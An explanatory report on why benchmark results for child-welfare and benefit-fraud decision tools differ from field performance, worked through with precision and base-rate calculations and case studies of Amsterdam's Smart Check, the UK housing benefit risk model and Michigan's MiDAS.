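# Why pre-deployment benchmarks fail to predict field performance in caseworker settings

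## What do caseworker tools do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Public agencies that protect children or pay benefits have more cases than their staff can examine closely, and many use software to help choose which to examine. A decision-support tool gives a caseworker a score, a flag or a suggested answer, and the caseworker makes the decision. "Caseworker" here means anyone who screens reports, checks claims or advises clients in child welfare or public benefits, whether at an agency or a nonprofit. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 US states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare and 11 were using it. The paper also notes that algorithms inform government decisions on unemployment benefits and public housing.

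Before deployment, agencies and developers usually judge a caseworker tool on a benchmark, which is a test that uses stored cases or set questions and doesn't affect live cases. Field performance is what happens to decisions, and to the people they concern, once the tool is in routine use. It has often differed from benchmark performance, mostly for the worse but sometimes for the better. Part of the difference comes from the tools and part from the measures, since benchmark and field figures can describe quite different things.

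### Three decisions

The decision with the shortest deadline is whether to investigate a report about a child. US agencies received about 4.365 million reports of suspected maltreatment in fiscal year 2024 and accepted 47.1% of them for a response, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal statistics. Most states have specialised units to make this decision, and most require staff to establish the type and severity of the suspected maltreatment before accepting a report, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *State Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN) Policies Database Fact Sheet Series* (2022). Staff rely on what the caller tells them and on the agency's files. For example, the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Screening Decisions and Response Time for Child Intakes* (2023) allows hotline counsellors to read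 investigators' notes on earlier reports.

Child welfare workers have hours at most for many decisions about how to respond to a report. In Washington, DC, a hotline worker sends a social worker at once if told of immediate danger, and a team that meets three times a day decides on the other reports, according to *What Happens After You Report Child Abuse and Neglect*, a guide from CFSA, the city's child welfare agency. An accepted report usually leads to interviews with the child and the caregiver, and it can end in the child's removal. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) lists about 105,000 children whom agencies found to be victims, and about 40,000 whom they did not, who entered foster care between the report and 90 days after the agency closed its response with a finding. A child with several reports can be counted more than once.

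Deciding whether to check a benefit claim for fraud or error takes longer. A claims examiner or fraud investigator compares the claim with payment histories and with records from employers, tax authorities and other agencies. The check may happen before the first payment or years after the last one. An honest claimant may have to supply documents and may have a payment suspended. If the agency finds that a claimant cheated, the claimant must repay the money, usually with a penalty, which in US unemployment insurance is at least 15% of the overpayment.

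Agency staff decide whether a person is eligible for a programme by applying its rules to the person's income, household and circumstances. For US food assistance, they normally have 30 days to decide, or seven for the poorest households. Advisers at nonprofits also assess eligibility, but with less time and no formal power to decide, and often with the client in the room. A family wrongly judged ineligible can go without food or medical care it has a right to, while one wrongly judged eligible can end up in debt when the agency finds the mistake.

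What counts as a correct decision differs across these tasks. The rules usually determine whether someone is eligible, if the facts are complete. Fraud has either happened or not, but the agency finds out only by investigating. Judging whether a child will come to harm requires a forecast, and the agency's response may change the outcome.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest tools apply fixed rules to matched records. For example, the software flags a claim if the wages on it differ from those an employer reported. The system Michigan used to look for unemployment fraud worked this way. Such a rule is easy to state and gives the same result every time, but a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a payment listed under different weeks in the two records.

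Statistical risk scores replace the hand-written rule with a formula that developers fit to past cases. The formula uses many facts about a person or household to estimate how likely some recorded event is. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which hotline staff use in a Pennsylvania county. To turn scores into flags, someone must set a cut-off above which a case deserves further investigation.

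Language models, which generate text in reply to a question or instruction, are the newest caseworker tools. A caseworker can use one to look up a policy, summarise a file or draft a case note. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) argues for AI in child welfare as a way to cut the time workers spend on documentation and searching for policy guidance. Benchmarks for these tools usually consist of questions with known answers, and the score is the share answered correctly. The measures below apply only where a tool's answers reduce to a yes or a no, such as "eligible" or "not eligible". Language-model tools are also less fixed than a formula. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists three ways they can change after testing: the provider releases a new version of the model, the organisation rewrites its instructions to the model, or the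 documents the model draws on change.

### Right and wrong flags in 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs a risk score on 1,000 stored cases and knows which of them needed an investigation.

| Score | Truly needed investigation | Nothing wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Middle | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Low | 10 | 540 | 550 |
| **All** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

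The base rate is the share of all cases that have the feature the tool looks for, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The other measures depend on where the agency sets the cut-off, for example whether it flags only the high scores or both the high and middle scores.

| Measure | Calculation | Flag high only | Flag high and middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | right flags ÷ all flags | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% | 90 ÷ 450 = 20% |
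| Recall | right flags ÷ all true cases | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ all cases with nothing wrong | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 360 ÷ 900 = 40% |
| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ all cases | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% | 360 ÷ 1,000 = 36% |

Precision matters most to a caseworker working through flagged files, because it is the chance that the next file is worth the effort. Recall matters to whoever is responsible for the cases that were missed. The false positive rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, but they can give different results when an auditor compares groups of people. The share equals the rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing wrong, so if two groups both have a false positive rate of 10% but have base rates of 10% and 50%, their shares will be 9% and 5%.

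Precision also moves with the base rate, even when the tool itself has not changed. If *b* is the base rate, then

precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

With the cut-off at "high" and a base rate of 10%, the tool's precision is 40%, as shown in the table. In an office where only 2% of cases are true ones, its precision would drop to about 11% if recall stayed at 60% and the false positive rate at 10%.

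All of these calculations assume that the true cases are known, but agencies seldom have that information and must rely on their own past findings. In 2024, the rate at which states found children to be victims of maltreatment ranged from 1.2 per 1,000 in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, a gap that Child Welfare Monitor attributes largely to differences in policy and practice.

### What AUC leaves out

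Developers of risk scores often report a single number instead, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the tool scores a random true case above a random case where nothing was wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented agency has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The true case falls in the higher band in 64,800 of them, and both cases fall in the same band in 18,900. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (64,800 + 9,450) / 90,000 = 0.825.

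The AUC is 0.825 whichever cut-off the agency chooses, although one produces 150 flags and the other 450, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided every estimate by 100, the estimates would be too low to justify major surgery even for women at extreme risk, but the AUC would stay the same.

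Choosing the cut-off means weighing one kind of mistake against the other. Doctors who use the ovarian model often operate more extensively once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. The invented agency would face the same ratio if it also flagged the middle band, adding 30 correct flags and 270 wrong ones. A statistician can't determine from the data whether missing a child is nine times as bad as an unneeded investigation. Rules of thumb for AUC leave out this judgement. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, treats a value above 0.9 as excellent, whereas Van Calster and colleagues hold that no value makes a model useful, because AUC doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. Their view is more helpful to an agency that must act on the scores.

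AUC also doesn't measure how staff use the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If staff at the invented agency did the same, the 300 middle scores would change no decisions, but the AUC would still be 0.825.

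### From stored cases to live ones

A benchmark can test a tool on cases set aside from the data collected to build it, or on cases from another place or a later period, which is a harder test. Both methods measure how well the tool's output matches recorded outcomes, at little cost and with no risk to anyone. Neither shows whether the same data will arrive complete and on time on a working day, or how a caseworker will respond to the output.

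A silent test runs the tool on current cases while hiding its output from the people making decisions. Medical researchers, who call this a silent trial, have used it most. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, used one to test a model that read ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict who would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 on new patients, and at its chosen cut-off it flagged every new kidney. Most of the drop in accuracy came from a change in file format between the old and new images, and converting the new files brought the AUC back to 0.84.

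Silent tests can also confirm a benchmark. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, in line with the developers' expected precision of about 20%. However, 12 of the 100 received rental assistance through the existing process, which may have kept some of them housed and lowered the count.

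Nobody sees the output in a silent test, so the test provides no evidence about how far caseworkers follow the tool (reliance) or about their decisions against its recommendation (overrides). These can first be observed in a pilot, a limited period of live use in which the output affects real cases. But pilot staff may be volunteers with extra training, and the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to ask whether early findings will hold at larger scale and as people change their behaviour. Routine use shows how the tool performs at scale and reveals rare errors. Neither a pilot nor routine use can show by itself what would have happened without the tool.

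To measure a tool's effect, an agency needs a comparison, and random assignment gives the most reliable one. It can build a randomised trial into a pilot or gradual roll-out by drawing lots for who gets the tool, or who gets it first. In child welfare, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills) describes a trial with 4,681 observations among workers who decide which reports to investigate. A trial gives the average effect of one version of a tool in one setting. If there is no effect, researchers cannot tell whether the score was poor or staff ignored a good one, unless they also recorded what staff did.

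### Three meanings of "field performance"

A tool's field performance can mean the accuracy of its output on live cases, the accuracy of the decisions caseworkers make with it, or its effect on the people concerned.

In the invented agency, the accuracy of caseworkers' decisions can differ from the accuracy of the tool. Suppose the tool flags only high scores, and 60 of its 150 flags are correct. Caseworkers override 70 flags, ten of which are true cases, and investigate 20 unflagged cases, ten of which are also true. They therefore open 100 investigations, 60 of them justified. Precision is 40% for the tool and 60% for the decisions, while recall is 60% for both, since each identifies 60 of the 100 true cases. Less careful caseworkers using the same tool could have been less accurate than its flags.

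Neither percentage measures whether any child was safer. An investigation can find real danger without leading to useful help, and a justified investigation can still harm a family. Effects on people are also the hardest of the three to define. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, point out that public agencies define their outcomes poorly and inconsistently, and that a person's situation may stabilize and worsen again several times, so even when to measure success is disputable.

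Each meaning of accuracy requires different evidence. A silent test can establish the accuracy of the tool's output. Establishing the accuracy of decisions requires live use and a way to learn the truth about cases that staff did not act on. To establish an effect on people, an agency needs data on their outcomes and a credible comparison with similar people whose caseworkers did not have the tool.

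## Why were flags right less often in use than in testing?

Flags from two European benefit tools were right less often in use than earlier tests had suggested. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which looked for faulty welfare applications, beat caseworkers in internal tests but did no better than them in a live pilot and increased the number of investigations. In the UK, about two-thirds of the high-risk housing benefit claims that councils reviewed in a pilot needed a change, compared with about one-third in routine use. The most likely reason in Amsterdam is that faulty applications were far more common in the data behind the tool than among ordinary applications. In the UK, councils changed both which claims they reviewed and how they reviewed them, and the published figures don't show how much each change mattered.

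### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an account of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*. The city started designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

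The tool scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that staff can see what raised a score. The tool flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

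The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The figures differ so much because the training data included only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. Labels from past investigations can also pass on the investigators' biases, and the city admitted that its labelling left room for interpretation.

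In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to a silent test, although some of the applications were more than a year old. Because the experts re-investigated only flagged applications, the test measured wrong flags better than missed cases.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, and by that measure the model was biased. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had checked its caseworkers the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch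 nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers refitted it after reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data are worth investigating. Counting each of these Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of these non-Western cases as 0.83 gives 50 in both groups. Weighting the remaining cases the opposite way also gives 50 in each group. A model fitted to the weighted data is less likely to give high scores for characteristics that merely correlate with nationality.

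On the 2021–22 applications, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. Reweighting also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. In internal tests, the tool was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, therefore described the tool as better than staff at picking applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

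### What happened in the live pilot

Smart Check first affected real applicants in a 2023 pilot, which ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Municipality of Amsterdam. It scored nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement officer checked each flag before a colleague started a full investigation, and staff could still refer applications that the tool had not flagged. Pulitzer Center describes people reviewing the same applications alongside the tool, but Lighthouse Reports states that the tool fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the tool's results.

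The tool was supposed to reduce investigations, but the number went up. The chance of finding an investigation-worthy application was almost the same as under the old process. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Parents fared worse than people without children.

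In late November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a shorter overview, dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.) The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy contract. It went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

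### The effect of a lower base rate

The original model's published test figures for Dutch applicants indicate roughly how much a lower base rate could have reduced precision in Amsterdam. The model flagged 34.58% of these applicants and wrongly flagged 13.70%, and its false positive rate was 25.86%.

Out of 1,000 such applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 209 were true cases and 137 had done nothing wrong. If those 137 were 25.86% of all applicants who had done nothing wrong (the false positive rate), then about 530 applicants had done nothing wrong and the other 470 were true cases. That makes the base rate 47% and recall 209 ÷ 470, or about 44%. The right-hand column below keeps recall and the false positive rate the same but lowers the base rate to 7%.

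| Per 1,000 applicants | Test data (47% true) | If 7% were true |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 470 | 70 |
| Nothing wrong | 530 | 930 |
| Right flags | 209 | 31 |
| Wrong flags | 137 | 240 |
| **Precision** | **60%** | **11%** |

At the lower base rate, the model would still flag about 270 people per 1,000, almost four times as many as the old process did, which fits the rise in investigations.

However, the 11% is an illustration, and the true figure was probably higher. The 7% is the share of people whom caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows how many applications deserved investigation. Caseworkers were often wrong about the people they flagged, and they must have missed others. A council of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city put fraud at around 3% of applications, but an honest mistake can also be reason to investigate. Precision would be 5% if 3% of applications deserved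 investigation, and 30% if 20% did.

The false positive rate might also have been lower for live applicants. In the training data, the city had investigated even the people with nothing wrong, so their applications may have looked unusual. An ordinary application should be easier to recognise as harmless. The calculation also uses figures for the original model, while the pilot used the reweighted one, which may have had a different recall and false positive rate.

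The pilot results also suggest a precision above 11%. The tool was about as good as the old process at finding applications worth investigating, and somewhat under half of the old process's investigations found something. For 40% of the pilot's flags to be right, for example, the base rate would have to be about 28%, given the recall and false positive rate above. The lower base rate therefore explains why precision fell, but it probably fell much less than the table shows.

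### What a higher cut-off could have repaired

Amsterdam could have flagged fewer people by raising the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports concludes that a cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the pilot and that the city could easily have fixed this part of the problem. A cut-off that suits stored investigations is too low for live applications because the base rate is lower among live applications.

Suppose that the score was an accurate probability for the stored cases, and that half of those cases were true. A stored case with a score of 0.56 would then have odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27 to 1, of being true. If only 7% of applications are true cases, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.10 to 1, or a probability of roughly 9%. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being true cases.

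The city could have found out before the pilot that a cut-off of 0.56 would produce too many flags. A silent test that covers every application over eleven months shows what share the tool would flag at any cut-off, and the city could have compared that share with the caseworkers' 7%. This comparison needs no new investigations, because it doesn't depend on whether the flags were right.

A higher cut-off would have missed more true cases, and it might not have restored precision to 60%. With a base rate of 7%, reaching that precision would require the tool to flag true cases at about 20 times the rate at which it flagged other applicants. In the test figures for Dutch applicants, it flagged 44% of true cases and 26% of the rest, a ratio of 1.7. Even a cut-off that caught only 20% of true cases would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1% of other applicants. Smart Check could have achieved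 this only if true cases were heavily concentrated among its highest scores.

Moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the scores. If the tool ranks applications no better than caseworkers do, a higher cut-off can reduce the number of investigations to the old level, but those investigations will find no more errors than before. Bias can also persist. If women whose applications have no errors tend to score higher than men whose applications have no errors, raising a single cut-off will spare many people of both sexes, but women will usually still be over-represented among those wrongly flagged.

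### Could chance explain the reversed bias?

The pilot was small enough that chance could have affected its result. The size of that effect depends on how many men and women the tool wrongly flagged. A rough calculation can assume 1,600 applications, half from women, and try several false positive shares for men. The last column gives the range of true ratios compatible with the pilot's result at the 95% level, where a ratio of 1 means no bias.

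| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged (22% more) | Range for the true ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (40 of 800) | 6.1% (49 of 800) | 0.81 to 1.83 |
| 15% (120 of 800) | 18.3% (146 of 800) | 0.98 to 1.52 |
| 30% (240 of 800) | 36.6% (293 of 800) | 1.06 to 1.40 |

The test figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, 13.7% and 17.7%, are closest to the middle row. In that row, chance alone could just about have produced the pilot's gap between women and men. If the tool wrongly flagged many more people in the pilot than in testing, the bottom row is the better guide, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

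Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole swing from a bias against men to a bias against women. In the earlier test, men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged, so the ratio of women to men went from 0.88 to 1.22. Under the middle row's assumptions, and if the earlier test was no larger than the pilot, chance would produce a swing of this size in either direction about 4% of the time. The earlier test covered more months and may well have been larger, which would make chance even less likely. But the city examined several groups, which raises the odds that at least one result would swing by chance. The reversal for Dutch nationals is not fully separate evidence, since the same people appear in both comparisons.

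Something other than chance therefore probably contributed, but nobody has established what. One possibility is that the weights, which the developers had worked out from past investigations, were wrong for the people who applied in 2023. This could explain the reversal by nationality more easily than the reversal by sex, because the developers had not adjusted the weights for sex. Staff may also have judged flags differently in the pilot, when their decisions affected real people. The pilot's bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, against women and Dutch nationals, and staff judgements decided which flags counted as wrong. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it re-ran the analysis, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

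### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Even without the reversal, Amsterdam could not easily have made Smart Check fair by every reasonable measure. In testing, the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
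| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| Recall (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, both among all applicants and among those who had done nothing wrong. But among flagged applicants, 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing wrong, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected equal precision as too focused on the tool's efficiency.

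The two goals pull apart because the groups have different base rates. If *b* is a group's base rate, then

false positive share = recall × *b* × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

If two groups have the same precision and the same false positive share, recall × *b* must also be equal, so the group with the higher base rate must have lower recall. Suppose the developers had kept the Dutch figures and given non-Dutch applicants the same precision and false positive share. The tool could then have found only 35% of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants, compared with 44% among Dutch ones. The city would have had to deliberately miss a larger share of true cases in one group, or accept a difference in one of the other measures.

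If non-Dutch recall had stayed at 59% while the false positive share fell to the Dutch level, precision for non-Dutch applicants would have risen to 72%, and the gap in precision between the groups would have grown from 6 percentage points to 12. Reweighting had a similar effect in practice, narrowing the gap in false positives but widening the gap in precision.

Lighthouse Reports describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. That is a fair description when recall must also stay similar, but a developer who lets recall differ can equalise any two of these measures. The calculation assumes the base rates are accurate. They come from the city's own labels, so if investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% comes from that tendency.

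None of these measures would have protected groups the city did not check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Dividing applicants more finely also leaves fewer people in each group, so a pilot of 1,600 applications would have had little chance of detecting such a bias.

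### The UK housing benefit tool

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes in Britain pay their rent. Local councils run it with rules and funding from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which ranks claims by a risk score and pays councils to review those at the top. The score comes from a statistical model that estimates the chance that a claimant's circumstances have changed. Unlike Amsterdam, DWP included age and gender in its model, along with the claimant's capital, type of tenancy and number of dependants.

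DWP piloted the tool with 16 councils in 2019. According to DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, 64% of reviews of high-risk claims led to a change in the benefit, compared with 22% for medium-risk claims. DWP took this as proof that the model was a good predictor and told councils to review the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country each year. It did not say in the circular how it had chosen the councils or the claims they reviewed, or how many reviews they did.

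After three years of use, only about one in three reviews found that the claimant was receiving the wrong amount, according to DWP data that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and published in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The group opposes this kind of profiling, but both this figure and the pilot figure come from DWP. They may count slightly different things, since the pilot figure covers any change to the benefit and Big Brother Watch refers to wrong payments.

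Unlike in the Amsterdam comparison, both UK figures come from reviews of live claims, so a benchmark built from unrepresentative stored cases can't explain the difference between them. But the routine reviews differed from the pilot in other ways.

| | 2019 pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Councils | 16 | 267 in the first year, 239 in the second |
| Claims | High- and medium-risk | Highest-scoring claims nationally, up to a fixed number |
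| Review at the start | Claimant supplies all details again | Council checks the claim and seeks evidence from the claimant where possible |
| Reviews that led to a change or found a wrong payment | 64% of high-risk, 22% of medium-risk | About one-third |

The fixed number of reviews is one possible cause of the drop. Amsterdam fixed the cut-off and let the number of flags vary, whereas DWP fixed the number of flags. As DWP's *A5/2022* (2022) notes, parts of the Housing Benefit caseload were shrinking every year, but the number of high-risk claims stayed at 400,000. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* puts that at about a fifth of all claimants. If the caseload shrinks under a fixed quota, councils have to review claims with lower scores.

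The quota could explain the whole drop only if it had greatly changed the mix of claims reviewed. If the riskiest claims still needed a change 64% of the time and the others 22%, an overall rate of one in three would mean that nearly three-quarters of the reviewed claims were no riskier than the pilot's medium band. Councils may not have worked that far down the list. Big Brother Watch estimates that about £4.4 million went on fruitless checks, which would cover about 205,000 reviews at DWP's rate of £21.43 each. If two-thirds of reviews were fruitless, councils carried out only about 308,000 in total over the three years, fewer than DWP had planned for one full year.

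Less thorough reviews could have lowered the share of flags that proved right, even if the tool hadn't changed. In the pilot, claimants had to supply all their details again, mostly on postal forms. When DWP relaunched the paused scheme during the pandemic, it let councils start from the information they already had and seek evidence from claimants where possible, according to DWP's *A9/2020* (2020). A council that asks fewer questions will find fewer changes, so the tool's flags will look less accurate. By 2022, DWP was again telling councils to seek evidence from claimants, but it did not require claimants to resupply all their details.

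Earlier reviews could also have left fewer errors to find. When a council corrects a claim, it removes errors that may have built up over years, so a second review soon afterwards is less likely to find anything. DWP's monthly list did not exclude claims that a council had already reviewed. Councils could skip anyone they had reviewed in the past 12 months, but they then had to move further down the list.

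Some flags may have correctly identified a change in circumstances without leading to a correction. DWP told councils in 2022 that the model picks out claims where a change is likely, not necessarily an overpayment. Tenants in supported or temporary housing, for example, scored high, but changes in their circumstances often had little effect on their benefit. DWP therefore allowed councils to choose lower-risk claims instead if they had other ways of catching changes. It also warned that careless record-keeping could make a council's results look worse than they were.

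DWP would need results by council, year and position on the list to find out which of these causes mattered most. The score may still have been working even though only one-third of flags were right. That rate is above the 22% for medium-risk claims in the pilot, and a tool can keep ranking claims in a useful order while the share of right flags falls. A fairer test would compare high- and medium-risk claims that councils reviewed in the same year and by the same method.

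DWP judged the scheme mainly by money. In its analysis of the first year, it weighed past and future overpayments against underpayments and against errors that councils would have caught anyway. It concluded in 2022 that the scheme "had delivered as intended", with variation between councils. That conclusion came two years before Big Brother Watch published its figures, so it does not address them. The savings DWP counted also don't include the burden on people whose claims were correct. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a web page for claimants, warns that the council will suspend a claim if the person doesn't complete the review within a month.

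The scheme is still running, and DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025* (2025) discusses its move from a sixth to a seventh year. For 2026/27, DWP has asked Test Valley to review only claims from people of pension age. Their incomes and households may change less often than those of younger claimants, so neither the pilot's 64% nor the one-third from later use is a safe forecast for them.

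## What testing preceded the Michigan and Dutch benefit fraud failures?

Officials in Amsterdam and the UK could compare early results with later ones, but no pre-launch accuracy results have become public for the two best-known failures of benefit fraud detection. In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS produced tens of thousands of fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015, and the state later reversed most of them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority began scoring childcare benefit applications with a risk model in 2013, and the model became part of a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. On the available evidence, neither system was evaluated before launch, so neither case is evidence that a benchmark misled an agency.

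### What Michigan checked before launch

In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr traces MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to the state's money problems after the 2008 recession. The Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency also wanted to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, answer claims faster and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

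The agency wrote the "logic trees", the if-then rules that decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. A software company, FAST Enterprises, coded them into its existing commercial product. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, advised on fraud policy and managed the project. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes these roles in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by claimants. CSG urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, but also advised that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to confirm or reject. The tender, which CSG had helped write, nevertheless asked for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a 2021 ruling in the same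 case.

As project manager, CSG mainly monitored the schedule, the budget and whether MiDAS met the agency's specification. Checking software against its specification can catch programming errors, but it can't show whether the rules flag the right people for fraud. Testing that would have required running the rules on old claims where an examiner or judge had already decided whether the claimant meant to deceive, and there is no sign that the agency did this.

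The agency launched MiDAS on time and under budget and soon declared it a success, pointing to fraud that the old system had missed. The number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times the old average. Without an accuracy test, the agency could not tell how much of that increase was real. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, later testified that the system had the occasional hiccup "but it did what we thought it was to do".

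The closest thing to an accuracy check that the court describes is an inquiry by two officials, Clayton Tierney and Stephen Geskey, into an alleged tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud. Tierney said they found none. The court gives no date or method for the inquiry, and the agency's later reviews suggested otherwise. A legal scholar quoted in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* objected that citizens should not be the "guinea pigs" for testing whether such a system works.

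### From a mismatch to a penalty

A case usually began when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and what the claimant had reported. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had opted for online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14. Under the rules, missing the deadline counted as proof that the claimant had knowingly deceived the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, so it could not distinguish fraud from a mistake.

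The wage comparison could create false mismatches. Employers reported wages by the quarter, whereas people claim benefits by the week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it could spread the quarter's wages evenly over every week. CSG had recommended this for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Suppose a woman earns $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Averaging assigns her $300 in every week, so all seven claims look false. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

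The questionnaire gave claimants little chance to clear up such an error. CSG had suggested that it state plainly that the matter concerned fraud and how much money was at stake. The agency's new form omitted both and did not warn people that failing to respond would count against them. Some people never saw the form. According to the claimants' allegations in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a 2019 appeals court ruling, MiDAS looked back over six years of claims and posted some questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using.

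After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of overpayments. Claimants had to repay the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, with the higher multiple for overpayments of $500 or more. They had 30 days to appeal. If they did not appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then garnish their wages.

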